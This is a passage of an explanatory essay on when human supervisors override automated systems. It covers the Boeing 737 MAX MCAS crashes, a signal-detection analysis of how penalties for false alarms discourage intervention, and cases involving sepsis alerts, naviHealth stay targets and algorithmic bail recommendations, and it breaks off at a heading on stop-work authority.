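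Pilots use the same stabiliser to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its path without anyone pushing or pulling on the control column. The column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the stabiliser. A pilot can counter a badly set stabiliser by pulling on the column, but has to keep pulling.

Report ASR-19-01, the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, describes how the original MCAS worked:

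1. It could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted.
2. If the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold, it moved the stabiliser in the nose-down direction.
3. Once the angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches on their control wheels.
5. If the measured angle was still too high 5 seconds after they stopped trimming, MCAS gave another nose-down command.

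When a sensor is stuck on a high reading, the measured angle never falls. MCAS then never moves the stabiliser back, and it repeats its command every time the pilots finish correcting the last one.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In March 2016, Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees so that the system would work at lower speeds too, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

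### What the pilots had to do

Electric trim reversed what MCAS had done, but it didn't prevent the next MCAS command. To prevent that, the pilots had to set two cutout switches, which disconnected the motor that moved the stabiliser. This also disconnected their own electric trim, so they had to trim by turning a wheel in the cockpit by hand.

The order of these steps therefore mattered. A crew that cut the power while the stabiliser was still far out of position stopped MCAS but also lost electric trim, the easiest way to move the stabiliser back. In the NTSB's summary of the runaway stabiliser checklist, pilots were to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, set the cutout switches and trim manually. The summary has no step for restoring trim electrically before cutting the power.

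### The assumptions about reaction time

Before regulators approve an airliner, its manufacturer classifies how serious each possible failure would be, and the classification determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so the design did not need a backup sensor.

The classification relied on pilots to override MCAS. Following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the failure and counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would re-trim immediately and follow memorised procedures.

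Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator, says that the pilots could recover with the column alone, without the cutout switches. But the tests left out the sensor fault that would trigger MCAS. The pilots therefore had no false stall warning from the stick shaker, which rattles the control column, and no alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots on each of the three flights described below had to deal with all of these.

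The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports two figures of about 4 seconds and one of more than 10. They describe different things:

| Figure | Origin | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | FAA guidance | An assumption that pilots will recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure within this time |
| About 4 seconds | Boeing simulator session, 2012 | The time one pilot, helped by a colleague, took to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser during a tightening turn |
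| More than 10 seconds | The same assessments | The time another pilot took to use the cutout switch, with less teamwork; the pilot found the result catastrophic |

In later documents, Boeing calls a reaction time of 4 seconds "typical" and attributes the catastrophic result to the pilot's inability to stop the aircraft from going too fast. The committee quotes an international panel of regulators that gave the FAA's reaction-time figure as 3 seconds and found no studies to support the guidance.

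Results from two test pilots can show that a slow response is possible and dangerous, but not what share of airline pilots would be that slow. The Boeing engineer who described the session asked whether the company should treat the failure as catastrophic, on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Boeing recorded the 10-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that the company had told the FAA.

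In the simulator, the stabiliser kept moving until the pilot reacted. On a real flight, pilots could interrupt MCAS with electric trim and gain more time if they undid enough of each command, so the result doesn't mean that they had only 10 seconds to stop MCAS.

Boeing also assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than one. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble trimming against MCAS, an engineer wrote that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but he didn't consider this a safety issue. Attendees at a meeting two days later concluded that a faulty sensor was no reason to redesign MCAS. After the first crash, Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after only two activations if the pilot did not counter them.

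### Three flights with the same fault

| | Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor's reading compared with the right | About 20° higher | About 20° higher | About 59° higher |
| Electric trim | Countered the first commands | Countered MCAS for several minutes, then too little | Left the aircraft partly out of trim |
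| Cutout switches | Used, briefly reversed, then used until landing | Not used | Used after two commands, then apparently reversed |
| Trimming by hand | Worked | Not tried | Crew reported that it did not work |
| Outcome | Landed after about an hour and a half | Crashed about 11 minutes after take-off | Crashed about 6 minutes after take-off |

Lion Air 043 took off from Denpasar with a newly replaced left sensor that read too high. The stick shaker started at liftoff and continued for about 96 minutes. The captain handed control to the first officer, whose instruments were working, and established that his own were wrong. A third pilot, travelling in a spare cockpit seat, then told the captain that the aircraft was diving.

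The first officer trimmed the nose back up, but each time he stopped, the stabiliser started moving nose-down again a few seconds later. After three of these movements, he said the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain decided to treat the problem as a runaway stabiliser and used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, 2 minutes 22 seconds after he had radioed an urgency message about failed instruments. When he later reconnected the motor, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The crew trimmed by hand the rest of the way to Jakarta.

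The captain had stopped the right system without diagnosing the problem correctly. In his safety report, he blamed the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabiliser. The mistake didn't matter in the air, because the same switches disconnected both functions.

In the maintenance log, he left out information that the next crew and the engineers needed. He recorded the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light, but not the stick shaker, the runaway stabiliser or the cutout switches, which he or his crew had returned to normal after landing. He described the trim problem in the electronic safety report, but the airline's safety department did not acknowledge the report until about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

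Lion Air 610 took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 that morning. The stick shaker started again, and the airspeed and altitude warnings followed within 40 seconds. When the flaps finished retracting, automatic trim moved the nose down for 10 seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to come out again and trimmed the nose back up. With the flaps out, the crew had almost two minutes before MCAS became active again.

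They spent that time on the airspeed problem. The captain had asked the first officer to do the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not, and later asked which steps the captain meant. He then had trouble finding the checklist and at one point said there wasn't one. He started reading it 3 minutes 40 seconds after the captain's first request. Meanwhile the flaps had started retracting again, and the cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of this.

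MCAS then activated 21 times in a little over five minutes, or about once every 15 seconds. The captain countered nearly every activation and kept the stabiliser close to a normal position, but he never used the cutout switches. About a minute before the recording ended, he handed control to the first officer. KNKT's second-by-second account of the handover includes no warning about the repeated nose-down trim.

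Over the next four activations, MCAS moved the stabiliser for a total of 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed back for only 10. By the fourth, he was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, while the airworthiness rules allow at most 75 pounds in tests of brief, two-handed control. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Ethiopian 302 took off from Addis Ababa just over four months later. By then, the FAA had told airlines what a false angle-of-attack reading could do. It had also directed pilots to follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure and leave the stabiliser trim switches at cutout for the rest of the flight.

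According to the NTSB's summary of Ethiopia's preliminary report, MCAS first moved the nose down for 9 seconds. The captain began trimming 3 seconds later but reversed only part of the movement. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS activated again. He fully countered this second command, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

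Setting the switches stopped the stabiliser but left it nose-down. The captain had to keep pulling on the column, and when the crew tried the manual wheel, it did not work. The faster an aircraft flies, the harder the air pushes on its stabiliser and the harder the wheel is to turn. Ethiopia's preliminary report shows that the engines stayed near take-off thrust and the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed.

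About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short nose-up inputs from the pilots' electric trim switches. The pilots could have made these inputs only if someone had restored power to the trim motor. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

### Why the right procedure came too late

The crews on all three flights had a formal right to disconnect MCAS and working switches to do it, but two of the flights still crashed.

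The crew of Lion Air 610 needed to set two switches to override MCAS. The plane flew for more than nine minutes after the first automatic nose-down movement, but the crew could not spend all of that time concentrating on the stabiliser. The captain had to correct MCAS every 15 seconds, and the first officer had about one minute after taking control.

The Ethiopian crew found the switches much sooner, but by then electric trim was the easiest way to restore control, and setting the switches disconnected it. The NTSB's intervals imply that the second MCAS command started at least 17 seconds after the first, so the crew took well over the 10 seconds in Boeing's slow case to set the switches, though the captain had already interrupted MCAS with electric trim.

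**Observability.** Boeing expected pilots to notice the moving trim wheel, the changing flight path and the extra force needed on the control column. It also expected them to recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser. But MCAS trimmed intermittently. It stopped whenever the pilots trimmed against it and started again 5 seconds after they finished, so their corrections seemed to work for a while.

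The other alerts suggested an airspeed problem, and no cockpit display showed that MCAS was active. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors should have worked on every MAX, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which Lion Air had not chosen. KNKT thought that the crew of flight 043 would probably have reported this alert if they had seen it, and that the maintenance procedure for it would have revealed the faulty sensor.

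Norman described silent automation, but these pilots had plenty of signals and couldn't easily tell which one needed action first.

**Skill.** With Boeing's encouragement, the FAA had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training material. According to Euronews's (2019) summary of the Indonesian investigation, nobody had told the pilots of flight 610 how to respond quickly if the automated flight controls malfunctioned. The investigators blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

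Some of the missing skills had nothing to do with MCAS. The first officer of flight 610 could not recall the memorised airspeed steps, and instructors had previously noted that he had trouble identifying checklists. The Ethiopian crew knew about the cutout switches, but they also needed to know to restore trim and control the aircraft's speed before relying on the trim wheel. Practice with the switches on a slow, well-trimmed aircraft would not teach this.

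**Headroom.** On flight 610, the captain was holding the aircraft up while the first officer read a checklist, worked the radio and answered a series of instructions to change direction. At one point, the first officer didn't respond to the controller because he was still reading. On flight 043, one pilot flew, another dealt with the checklists and a third, an off-duty pilot who happened to be travelling to Jakarta, could watch what the aircraft was doing. His presence gave that crew more headroom.

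These failures made each other worse. Because the crew of flight 610 could not easily see what the system was doing, they turned to the wrong checklist, and their difficulty finding it took up the first officer's attention, leaving nobody free to notice the pattern in the trim. A longer MCAS pause would have given the captain more time, even if nobody had explained the system to him. A clear message that the stabiliser was moving because of a bad sensor might have made the extra time unnecessary.

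### The dispute over crew performance

Fortune (November 2018) quoted Roger Cox, a former airline pilot and retired NTSB investigator, who wanted to know why one crew had coped with the fault and the next had not. According to the article, the pilots of flight 610 had kept the aircraft under control for about 10 minutes before the final dive. The aviation website Code7700 argues that this crew could have survived, though its case study is an opinion, not an official investigation.

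Official investigators made a similar argument about the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, focused mostly on MCAS. In its comments, the NTSB agreed that the nose-down commands belonged in the probable cause but said the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, also thought the report paid too little attention to crew performance, particularly before MCAS first activated. Both bodies thought the way the crew worked together was part of the explanation.

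Substantial evidence supports this view. The Ethiopian crew had guidance that neither Lion Air crew had received. High thrust and incomplete electric trim made the aircraft harder to control, and the crew could have changed both. The pilots of Flight 043 recovered from this fault using the procedure as written, so the crashes were not inevitable once the sensor failed.

But the pilots of flight 043 didn't respond as Boeing had assumed either. They needed several nose-down movements and more than two minutes, and the captain thought a different system had failed. They also had two advantages that Boeing could not count on: the third pilot, and an engineer who had told the captain about the replacement sensor before departure. FlightGlobal reports that KNKT thought the engineer's briefing "may have helped".

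The surviving crew was not clearly better in every respect. KNKT called the captain's decision to continue to Jakarta "highly unusual". Boeing had records of 30 flights with stick-shaker activation between 2001 and 2018. The crew turned back on 21 of them and continued to their destination on only five, including this one. The captain's incomplete log entry also made the fault harder for engineers to find. Sorting the crews into good and bad pilots therefore doesn't explain much.

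Three flights, with one recovery, are too few to estimate reliably how often airline pilots in general would have succeeded. If the three were a random sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1 to 91 per cent. The one recovery shows that success was possible, but a manufacturer relying on an override as its main protection needs to know that nearly every crew will manage it.

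The NTSB's positions in 2019 and 2022 are compatible, because a crew's mistakes can contribute to an accident even if the design also depends too heavily on crews not making them. In ASR-19-01, the NTSB noted that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing expected, and concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect them. It recommended that manufacturers test their assumptions with all the alerts a failure could produce, and design systems so that foreseeable mistakes do less harm.

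### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in the United States in November 2020. Boeing describes three changes to MCAS:

- It activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree.
- It activates only once in response to a false reading.
- The pilots can always overcome its nose-down command by pulling on the column.

The new version of MCAS resembles the one Boeing had already built for the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the tanker's MCAS used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser once per activation. Pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the column, which they would do anyway if the aircraft's nose were dropping.

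These changes make recovery depend less on a quick diagnosis. A single false reading should no longer activate MCAS, and if a false activation occurs, the pilots have to counter only one limited command. Boeing says the changes will prevent the conditions of the Lion Air crash from ever happening again, but that depends on the two sensors not giving the same false reading.

The FAA also required a working sensor-disagreement alert on every MAX, revised checklists and new simulator training. In the simulator, pilots practise with a false angle-of-attack reading and its alerts, deal with a runaway stabiliser, and turn the manual trim wheel at different speeds. This training is much closer to what the crews faced than Boeing's original tests were. It still can't fully reproduce the surprise of a real failure, because pilots in training know something is about to go wrong.

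A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. European regulators therefore asked for a third source of angle-of-attack information, which Boeing agreed to provide by calculating the angle from other measurements. In December 2022 the US Congress required this enhancement and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. New MAX aircraft must have both features starting one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest model, and aircraft already in service must have them starting three years after that certification.

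A control for silencing the stick shaker would have helped the crew of flight 043, whose captain said the noise made communication difficult. But a pilot who misjudges which side is faulty could use it to silence a genuine stall warning.

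## Deciding to override, and what penalties for false alarms do

A pilot can make a mistake by silencing a genuine stall warning or by obeying a false one. Any supervisor who must decide before the facts are certain faces the same two risks, and reducing one usually increases the other. Which risk they prefer depends partly on what they expect to happen to them after each kind of mistake.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

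Signal detection theory is a mathematical model of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. For an override, it gives four possible outcomes:

| | Supervisor intervenes | Supervisor lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless action | False alarm | Correct pass |

The supervisor stops a share H of harmful actions (the hit rate) and a share F of harmless ones (the false-alarm rate).

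The model treats the evidence as a single number, x, for how suspicious an action looks. Harmless actions produce a bell curve of such numbers. Harmful actions produce another of the same width but with a higher average. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point above which the supervisor intervenes, measured from midway between the averages. Both can be calculated from the two rates:

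d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier for response times, so it turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A supervisor who stops 84 per cent of harmful actions and 16 per cent of harmless ones has z-values of about 1 and −1, which makes d′ about 2 and c about 0. A positive c means the supervisor waits for stronger evidence before stopping an action.

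Supervisors with different criteria can be equally accurate. Suppose half of all actions are harmful and two supervisors both have a d′ of 2. The first, with c at 0.5, stops 69 per cent of harmful actions and 7 per cent of harmless ones. The second, with c at −0.5, stops 93 per cent of harmful actions and 31 per cent of harmless ones. Both are right 81 per cent of the time, but the first misses more than four times as many harmful actions. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy can hide such differences in comparisons of AI decision aids. It adds that how much evidence an analyst considers enough can depend on whether the AI's recommendation matches the analyst's own view.

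Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to study how well people detect an AI system's errors. The theory's two measures need different remedies. A clearer display may raise sensitivity, while a warning about unnecessary reports mostly moves the criterion. The proposal also covers unfair outputs, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a hiring system shortlists men and women at equal rates but makes more mistakes about women. A reviewer's objection is a hit if fairness means equal error rates and a false alarm if it means equal selection rates. The paper is a theoretical argument with examples, so it doesn't measure how sensitive real overseers are.

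### How much evidence is enough

The best criterion depends on how common harmful actions are and what each mistake costs. Suppose a share p of actions is harmful and correct decisions cost nothing. Intervening is worthwhile when letting the action pass has the higher expected cost:

P(harmful | x) × cost of a miss > P(harmless | x) × cost of a false alarm

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an action is harmful are the starting odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more often harmful actions produce that evidence than harmless ones do. The supervisor should therefore intervene when the likelihood ratio exceeds

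β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)

For two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′ multiplied by x. The best criterion is therefore

c = ln β/d′

Suppose a clerk with a d′ of 2 checks 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent (p = 0.01). A missed fraud costs the firm $1,000, and holding up a genuine payment costs it $10. Then β is 99 × 0.01, or 0.99, and c is almost zero. The clerk should hold any payment with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being fraudulent. By doing so, the clerk catches about 84 per cent of the frauds and holds about 16 per cent of the genuine payments.

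Genuine payments outnumber fraudulent ones by so much that about 95 per cent of the holds will look unnecessary afterwards. A manager who sees 19 needless holds for every fraud caught may conclude that the clerk has poor judgement, although no other criterion would cost the firm less.

### What a penalty changes

If the manager records each unnecessary hold as a mark against the clerk, and the clerk would pay $190 to avoid a mark, then a false alarm costs the clerk $200, including the firm's $10. The clerk still weighs a missed fraud at $1,000, so β rises to 19.8 and c to about 1.5.

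| Per 10,000 payments | No penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fraud at which the clerk holds a payment | 1% | 17% |
| Frauds caught, out of 100 | 84 | 31 |
| Genuine payments held, out of 9,900 | 1,583 | 63 |
| Share of holds that prove unnecessary | 95% | 67% |
| Cost to the firm | $31,600 | $69,500 |

The firm's losses more than double. They would be $100,000 without a clerk, so the penalty eliminates over half of what the clerk was saving the firm.

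The manager may still think the policy is working, because complaints about held payments almost disappear and one hold in three now catches a fraud, instead of one in 20. The extra 53 missed frauds may take months to surface, or may never be found.

Real clerks don't calculate β, and few firms know their costs this well. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on these figures. If nothing else changes, the more a false alarm hurts the supervisor, the more evidence the supervisor will want before intervening.

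### Why people miss rare targets

People tend to miss things that rarely appear, even when nobody penalises them, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched images for a target. When the researchers cut the share of images containing the target from 50 to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 per cent.

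Some of this is sensible when targets are rare. If both mistakes are equally bad, cutting p from 0.5 to 0.01 raises the best β from 1 to 99. A person with a d′ of 2 should then miss about 90 per cent of targets, because almost every suspicion would be wrong. The habit becomes dangerous when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as with a weapon in a suitcase. In the clerk's case, the high cost of missing a fraud almost exactly offsets the rarity of fraud, so the clerk should be as ready to intervene as if half of all payments were fraudulent and both mistakes cost the same.

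Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was higher by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. The shift did not differ reliably between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners, so experience may not protect a supervisor from it. Its size is less certain, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

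Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. A lapse of attention can look like a high criterion, because someone who isn't looking reports neither harmful nor harmless items. If a person with a d′ of 2 ignored a quarter of the items, their criterion would seem to be 0.4 instead of 0. Their measured d′ would also fall to about 1.5, but Caruso and colleagues found no consistent fall like this. Both explanations may be partly right, and removing penalties won't prevent misses caused by a supervisor's mind wandering.

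Payoffs seem to matter. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect. A penalty for false alarms would probably do the opposite, making supervisors even more reluctant to override when the need to do so is rare.

### Nurses and sepsis alerts

Many US hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, describes one such alert at UC Davis Medical Center. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse there, was sure the alert was wrong and thought the algorithm had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia. By her account, hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override, and she could be disciplined if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's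 blood, which carried a risk of infection, and the test was negative.

UC Davis disputed Beebe's account of the rules. It told the Journal that it recommends such protocols but doesn't require them, and that it disciplines nurses for an override only if the override is blatantly against standards of care. But a nurse decides whether to override based on the penalty she expects. If Beebe misunderstood the policy, she still had the same reason to comply, and the hospital could have changed that by making its position clear to staff.

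The union National Nurses United surveyed 1,042 nurses, and 24 per cent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of these, 17 per cent said they could override the algorithm, 31 per cent said they could not, and 34 per cent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. These are nurses' own reports to a union that has a position on the issue, and they don't show how often the nurses were right.

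Hospitals have a reason to be wary of overrides. If a nurse ignores a correct alert, which is a false alarm in the sense used here, the patient may die. The harm from a miss, which means following a wrong alert, varies. For Beebe's patient it was an unneeded blood test, but for a patient of Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, it could have been much worse.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that after a sepsis alert, a charge nurse told Hart to give an elderly woman intravenous fluids. He had seen her dialysis catheter and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted, and he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. Hart's refusal changed the treatment, but only because someone with more authority happened to overhear. A hospital could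 reasonably require strong evidence before a nurse skips a blood test, but much less before a nurse pauses a treatment that might be dangerous.

### naviHealth's length-of-stay targets

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, managed nursing-home care for private Medicare plans, which cover older and disabled Americans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compared each patient with a database of 6 million others and predicted how long the patient would need to stay. Journalists, plaintiffs, the company and a judge have all made statements about its use, and these carry different weight.

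The news outlet STAT obtained documents showing that naviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days in 2022 and within 1 per cent in 2023. According to an AI Incident Database article recounting STAT's findings, managers who missed the target faced discipline or firing. One former employee told STAT that naviHealth had fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork. STAT's own summary, in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, calls the 1 per cent figure an overall target.

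In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the patients' *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the defendants used these targets to deliberately limit employees' discretion, and that they discipline and fire those who deviate.

UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the lawsuit had no merit and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predicted stays "are estimates only".

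A STAT story reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' Finalist page describes Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. A federal judge later called that decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. The ruling did not address how naviHealth treated its staff.

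If STAT's reporting is right, the company could truthfully call the algorithm a guide while its targets left case managers little real authority. Suppose a manager has 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 16.6 days. A 1 per cent margin allows about three extra days across all 20 patients, so one patient who needs another week would exceed it unless others left earlier than predicted.

A target of this kind also penalises justified overrides. If the clerk in the earlier example lost $190 for every hold, including those that caught a fraud, the formula would become

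β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm + penalty)/(cost of a miss − penalty)

The clerk would then catch about 27 per cent of frauds, slightly fewer than with a penalty for false alarms alone. Once the penalty reached the clerk's own loss from a missed fraud, the clerk would have no reason to hold any payment.

### Judges and the cover of a recommendation

An organisation can have a similar effect without punishing anyone. If supervisors can defend themselves after a harmful outcome by saying "I followed the recommendation", they lose less from a miss. In the clerk's example, cutting the personal cost of a missed fraud from $1,000 to $50 would give the same β as raising the cost of a false alarm from $10 to $200.

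Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, looked for this effect in about 131,000 Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. Court officers could already tell judges whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

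In her model, judges set money bail when

P(misconduct if released) × personal cost of misconduct > P(detention) × personal cost of detention

The recommendation did not change the algorithm's predictions. If recommendations matter only because they convey predictions, judges who already knew the risk level should have made the same decisions as before. If a recommendation also shields judges from blame when a released defendant reoffends, the left side becomes smaller and judges should release more people without money bail.

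The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released on these terms rose by 15 percentage points from 31 per cent, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some of the rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, she estimates that the recommendation increased such releases by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

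That is good evidence that the recommendation changed decisions, but weaker evidence that fear of blame was the reason. Court records don't show what judges were worried about. Some may have deferred to the legislature, or preferred not to have to give a reason. The current abstract of Albright's paper says only that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions". The rise also doesn't show that judges made worse decisions, since the state wanted them to rely less on money bail.

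Elections are another test of whether judges respond to personal stakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct before trial changed little, which suggests that the judges had become more careful of their own position but no better at spotting dangerous defendants.

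### If false alarms cost the supervisor nothing

An employer might worry that supervisors who are never penalised for false alarms will stop far too much, and the formula supports this worry. If a false alarm costs the clerk nothing, β is zero and the clerk should hold every payment. The firm would then lose $99,000 per 10,000 payments, almost as much as with no clerk. A clerk who counted a false alarm as a $1 loss instead of $10 would hold 56 per cent of genuine payments and cost the firm about $57,000.

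But removing the penalty takes away only the extra $190. The clerk still has to phone the supplier and explain the delay, and most people dislike causing trouble for no reason. The aim is for the clerk to weigh a false alarm at the $10 it costs the firm. Telling clerks what a held payment costs would help, as would having them do the follow-up work themselves, as long as the work doesn't take so much time that it becomes a penalty. Policies that protect people who intervene in good faith, such as no-fault go-arounds in aviation, also leave the ordinary inconvenience in place.

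The worry is more serious when supervisors can't tell good overrides from bad ones. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 per cent of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Encouraging those judges to override more often would probably make decisions worse. A penalty would reduce bad overrides, but it would also discourage the judges who did better than the algorithm, and it wouldn't help anyone choose which recommendations to reject. The organisation should find out what the successful overriders know. If it can't teach that to the others, it could limit the override right to the kinds of case where people do better than the algorithm.

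### Feedback that improves judgement

Greater sensitivity reduces both kinds of mistake. If the clerk's d′ rose from 2 to 3, the firm's losses would fall from $31,600 to $13,300. With the $190 penalty still in place, the losses would be about $31,300, so the penalty would cancel almost all the improvement.

Feedback raises sensitivity only if it shows how the harmful actions differed from the harmless ones. Suppose the clerk holds a payment because the supplier's account number has changed. A colleague could point out that the supplier had confirmed the change by phone, and show the clerk where the firm records such calls so that the clerk can check there next time. A monthly count of unnecessary holds gives the clerk nothing new to look for, so the clerk can improve the figure only by holding fewer payments.

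Frequent feedback can also backfire when harm is rare. Caruso and colleagues found that people's criterion for reporting a target shifted more when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. They suggest that nearly all of this feedback confirms correct passes, which keeps reminding people that targets are rare. Summaries at the end of a block of trials had no reliable effect, but the evidence on these came from only one publication.

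Showing people more harmful cases is an alternative. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, led people to find more of the rare ones. False alarms also rose, so the improvement seems to have come at least partly from a lower criterion rather than from higher sensitivity alone. The bursts may still be worthwhile if misses do serious harm. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

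Researchers have also reduced the effect by giving people false feedback. In an experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, Schwark and colleagues told participants that they had missed targets in some of the cases they had correctly passed, and the participants then found more rare targets. An employer that tried this would risk losing its supervisors' trust in all later feedback.

Feedback should cover misses as well as false alarms. A needless stop usually produces an immediate complaint, while a miss may stay hidden. In bail decisions, harsh mistakes stay hidden instead, because nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released. If managers respond only to the mistakes they see, supervisors will learn to avoid those and make more of the others. A firm can correct for this by investigating a random sample of the actions its supervisors let through.

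### When repeated poor judgement may count

A string of false alarms is weak evidence against a supervisor. Even if the clerk in the example follows the best policy, there is about a 35 per cent chance that 20 holds in a row will all prove unnecessary. A fair reviewer judges a single intervention by whether stopping was reasonable, given what the supervisor could have known at the time and the possible harm from stopping or not stopping, rather than by whether the action turned out to be harmless.

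A longer record can count, but a high number of false alarms can have different causes. Suppose one clerk has a d′ of only 1 and uses the best criterion for that sensitivity. Another has a d′ of 2 but is overcautious, with c at −0.5. In 1,000 payments, each will hold about 310 genuine ones. The less sensitive clerk will catch about seven of the ten frauds and the cautious one about nine, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The less sensitive clerk needs training or better information, while the cautious one needs to know what a held payment costs. A manager needs results from many more known frauds to tell the two clerks apart, and seeded tests can supply them.

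It becomes fair to hold poor judgement against a supervisor once they have had enough time and information, have received specific feedback, and still do clearly worse than colleagues with similar cases. Even then, it is better to move them to other work for their overall record than to punish a particular false alarm, because colleagues may take the punishment as a warning not to intervene. But a supervisor who acts in bad faith, like the racist admissions overseer that Sterz and colleagues describe, has no claim to protection, even on the first occasion.

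Comparing supervisors with their colleagues also protects them from blame for a badly designed job. When nine in ten judges do worse than the algorithm they overrule, disciplining them one by one makes little sense, because the courts have probably given them a task without the information or feedback they need to do it well.

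## Stop-work authority and no-fault go-arounds

Colleagues learn from what happens to a person who intervenes, so an organisation that wants interventions should decide in advance who may stop the work, whether they need permission, who answers their call, who may restart the work, and what goes on the record of the person who stopped it. Two kinds of policy try to do this. Stop-work authority lets any worker halt a job they believe is unsafe. Under a no-fault go-around policy, an airline promises not to penalise pilots for breaking off a landing.

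### Platforms that kept pumping

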